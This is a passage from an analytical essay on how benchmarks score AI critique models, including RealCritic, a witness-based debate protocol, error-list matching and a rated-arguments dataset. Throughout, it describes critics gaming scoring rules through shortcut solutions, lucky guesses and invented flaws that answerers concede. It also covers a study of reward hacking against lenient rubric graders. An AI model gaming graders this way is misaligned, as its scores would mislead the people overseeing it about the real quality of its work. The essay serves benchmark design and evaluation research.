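Three models would have gained at least 3 points by ignoring the solution, and Llama would have scored about the same. These models evidently weren't taking the shortcut every time. But a developer who trained a critic to take it could raise the critic's score without improving its critiques. The gain for o1-mini may be overstated, because its direct score on ARC, a set of school science questions, was an oddly low 68%, while the other models got 87% to 94%.

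Tang and colleagues anticipated the shortcut, so they adjusted the prompt to discourage it and designed a check for two kinds of cheating: solving the problem before critiquing the solution, and pointing out an error but then getting around it with a separate solution. Experts reviewed 100 randomly sampled critiques and found that 98% followed the required format, so the researchers left the check out of the benchmark's regular scoring.

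That result makes it unlikely that critics often took the shortcut openly. With two failures in 100, the true rate is probably below about 7%. But the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because a critic that accepts a solution has no correction to write. If the sample resembled the benchmark, about half of the critiques concerned correct solutions, and many of those couldn't have revealed the shortcut.

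The check also covers only what the critic wrote, not how it reached the correction. A reasoning model such as o1-mini can solve the problem before it writes its response, then present a critique and a correction in the required order. The instructions for the check also don't include verifying that the alleged error exists. A critic could call a sound step poorly justified, reword it, and fix the real error further down without mentioning it, and its response might well pass.

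A critic can also earn credit by luck, because three of RealCritic's eight question sets are multiple-choice. With four options, a critic that rejects a wrong choice for an invented reason and then picks one of the other three at random is right a third of the time.

The rule can also deny credit that a critic has earned. A critic that correctly says the second discount applies to $60 but then miscalculates the tax would get nothing. When Tang and colleagues tested three models on wrong solutions only, the models corrected 74% to 85% of the solutions to school arithmetic problems but fewer than 20% of the solutions to olympiad problems. The low figure could mean that the models missed the errors, or that they found them but couldn't finish the problems.

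Giving the critique to a separate model, as Li and colleagues did with EnGRICH, prevents the critic from submitting its own solution, as long as the critique doesn't state the answer. Because the second model might solve the problem without help, a fair test would measure how much more often it succeeds with the critique than without it.

### Asking for proof of the error

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* requires the critic to support its claim with a witness, such as a counterexample, a violated constraint or a failing test. The witness must prove the error, and a judge must be able to check it by reading only a short part of the answer. The judge has a fixed checking budget and either upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. For critique A, the witness could be a one-line calculation showing that 10% of $60 is $6. Critique B can't supply a witness, because $80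 times 0.25 is $20.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

1. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, along with its own answer. A question counted only if that answer survived critiques from all the other models.
2. The other models answered the question. Its author then accepted each answer or alleged an error in it.
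3. The critic and the answerer could debate the allegation for up to five turns each.
4. The six models not involved in the dispute voted. A unanimous decision stood.
5. If the models disagreed, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. A second person reviewed low-confidence decisions, and a third broke ties.

The judges had to reject a critique if the answer was wrong but not for the reason given, which rules out B. They also had to reject complaints about very minor matters, which rules out most of C. A critique that mixed true and false claims still succeeded. Judges could reject a "shotgun" critique for making too many claims, but the researchers saw no such critiques. How D would fare therefore depends on whether six claims count as too many.

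The critics alleged about 620 errors. The model judges unanimously upheld 566, rejected 10 and left 44 to people. The paper's totals imply that people upheld about 27 of the 44, so roughly 96% of all the allegations succeeded. This doesn't mean that 96% of the critics' individual claims were true, since one real error was enough for an allegation to succeed. The critics also had an easier job than most, because many answers came from weak models and each critic could review and revise its critique up to five times before submitting it.

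One dispute shows why the researchers wanted people available. An answer about operators on an infinite-dimensional space mislabeled one measure of an operator's size as another. The critic pointed this out, and the answerer conceded. Five judges upheld the critic's claim, but GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer even though its explanation called the critique valid, so a person had to decide.

Judges are told to treat a concession as confirmation that the critic was right. This saves time when the answerer has recognised a real mistake. But a model that gives in easily might concede an invented flaw, and the critic would get credit for it. A judge who checked a sample of the conceded claims without seeing the debate could measure how often this happens.

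Critics may also claim that an answer leaves out too much to check in reasonable time, if they identify the gap. This is a fair complaint about some proofs, but allowing it could reward over-strict critics. GPT-5.5-xhigh, for example, rejected valid proofs on VerifierBench for omitting routine steps.

The method produced plausible rankings of the models as problem solvers, which had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human judges with individual models, even GPT-3.5. But the human judges had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, or about 2%, so even a poor replacement could not have changed the rankings much.

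The researchers also checked the critics' judgments against those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The agreement rate was 88% to 96%, depending on the critic. It was 95% for GPT-3.5, although that model answered only 16% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, this check compares only verdicts, not the reasons for them. The published F1 scores match 2a ÷ (1 + a), where a is the agreement rate, to within about 0.001. This happens when all the agreements concern the same kind of verdict, so the check probably gives little information about the other kind.

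An answer that survives may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed the error. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and found that 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% when one answer came from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both came from the four strongest models. The comparison can't detect errors that both answers share.

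Witnesses work well in mathematics and programming, where a short calculation or test can often prove an error, but less well for judging policy arguments or creative writing. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* acknowledges this limit and tests only mathematics.

### Matching claims against a list of errors

Matching claims against a list of known errors penalizes critics for finding real errors that aren't on the list, such as the unit mistake Gemini found in a materials science paper. VerifierBench also undercredits some correct claims, because a critic that misses the first fatal error but names a later one gets at most half credit.

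Kong and colleagues report 96.7% agreement between their matcher, gpt-oss-120b, and experts, but this doesn't test whether the experts' notes are complete. If an expert and the matcher use the same incomplete notes, both will mark a real but unlisted error as false, which counts as agreement.

The average may also hide frequent disagreement on borderline cases. Suppose 90% of critiques clearly match the notes or clearly don't, and the other 10% give a related but different reason. If all the disagreements fall among those borderline critiques, the matcher disagrees with experts on a third of them.

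*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that automatic graders can be too lenient. The researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, much as a critique can be checked against a list of errors. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel.

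Before training, gpt-oss-120b gave credit that most of the panel rejected on about 5% of all criteria. GPT-4o-mini did so on 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science ones, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so on 37% and 31%, respectively.

The researchers then looked at criteria that the answering model had just begun to satisfy, according to the grader. They measured the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

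So even a grader that agrees with the panel on 92% of criteria can make far more mistakes on the answers that training newly rewards. Kong and colleagues used the same model to compute their proof critic's training reward, so their 96.7% may overstate the matcher's accuracy on critiques from a critic trained to satisfy it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because comparing a critique with an expert's notes may be easier than grading a medical answer.

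Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader treated something missing or implied as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29%, the grader matched the answer to the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting a related but different concept or checking only that the topic was right.

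A matcher could make similar mistakes on the shop problem. It might credit any objection to step 3, whatever the reason, or treat C's complaint about clarity as a hint that the discounts are wrong. It might also accept the claim that the solution should have added the two discounts together. That claim is on the right topic, but taking 35% off $80 leads to the same wrong total of $54.60.

Gaps in the list of known errors lower measured claim precision and lenient matching raises it, so the two effects can cancel and make the figure look accurate. Suppose a critic makes 100 claims, 40 of them real, but the list includes only 24 of those real errors. The matcher accepts those 24 claims and wrongly accepts a fifth of the other 76, or about 15. Measured precision is 39%, almost the same as the true 40%. Yet about 12 of the 39 credited claims are false and 13 real ones get no credit, and a critic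 trained on these scores would learn from all 25 mistakes.

Accurate matching isn't enough if the list rewards only what a response includes. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't use them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A list of known errors could likewise encourage scattershot critiques if false claims aren't penalized.

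### When one good point outweighs several bad ones

Critique D's credit ranges from 0 to 1 in the comparison table because the rules differ in how much they penalize its other five claims. One argument for ignoring those claims is that if a critic finds a fatal gap in a proof, the proof fails no matter how many mistaken objections the critic also makes.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, score these two aspects of a critique separately. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where there is usually no answer key. Raters give each critique several scores from 0 to 1, including these three:

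- centrality: how much the argument depends on the claims under attack
- strength: how well the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true

A critique's strength multiplied by its centrality measures how far it refutes the whole argument. According to the raters' instructions, if a critique makes one sound point, this product should generally stay the same even if 90% of its arguments are wrong. The wrong arguments lower its correctness instead.

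One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only describes what she believes. The three raters rated this critique's strength 0, 0 and 0.1. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral assumption, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. All three raters gave it full strength.

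Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so verdict-only scoring would give them the same score. An automatic grader might also treat them alike. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a strength score of 0.9, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset.

On the shop problem, A and D would both get full marks for strength and centrality. D's correctness would be about 0.67, much higher than its claim precision of 0.17, because four of its six statements are true but claim precision gives no credit for the three about consequences of step 3. A benchmark that reports "correctness" should therefore specify which of these two measures it uses.

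Cooper and colleagues' raters also give an overall score, which false claims can lower. The instructions suggest that a perfect refutation in an unclear, rambling critique full of errors might deserve 0.5 instead of 1. Separate scores also seem practical. When raters disagreed widely about correctness, it was often because someone had poorly estimated the proportion of true claims, and these disagreements were usually easy to settle. Strength was harder to score when a critique only partly succeeded. Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give a vague critique that hinted at a good objection.

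The case against ignoring false claims is that a reader has to check them. If she checks D's six claims in random order and stops at the real error, she will check 3.5 on average, compared with one for A. If none of the six were real, she would check them all without finding an error. Even when one is real, she may have to check every claim, because an answer can contain more than one error.

Checking can take a long time. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique of a short text, though they gave it several scores. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, people spent about 90 hours judging claims. That is about half an hour per claim if the total covers all 186 claims they judged, including those from earlier trials, or about an hour and a half if it covers only the 61 in the main experiment. These were mostly claims that the models couldn't agree on, so ordinary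 ones should take less time.

In the SPOT test of scientific papers, about one in 16 of o3's claims matched an acknowledged error. If each claim takes half an hour to check, that is eight hours of checking for each confirmed error. This might be worthwhile for a journal trying to avoid a retraction, but it might not be for an author revising an early draft. Finding each error would also take longer in ordinary papers, because every paper in SPOT had a known error.

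A simple score can include this trade-off. Let k be the cost of checking one claim divided by the value of finding the error. A critique earns 1 if it names the real error, and loses k for every claim it makes:

score = (1 if the critique names the real error, otherwise 0) − k × number of claims

| Critique | Claims | Score when k = 0.05 | Score when k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
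| B | 1 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| C | 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| D | 6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

D is clearly worth reading when checking takes little effort, but it is worse than no critique when k is 0.2. Under this score, a critic that hasn't yet named the error gains from adding a claim only if the chance that the claim names it is greater than k. A one-in-16 guess is therefore just worth making when k is 0.05, but not when k is 0.2.

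The formula treats all claims as equally hard to check, but B's arithmetic takes seconds to refute and nobody can settle C's vague remark about rounding. Requiring a witness for each claim would make checking easier, so readers could tolerate longer lists. It would also stop a critic from making its claims too vague to refute.
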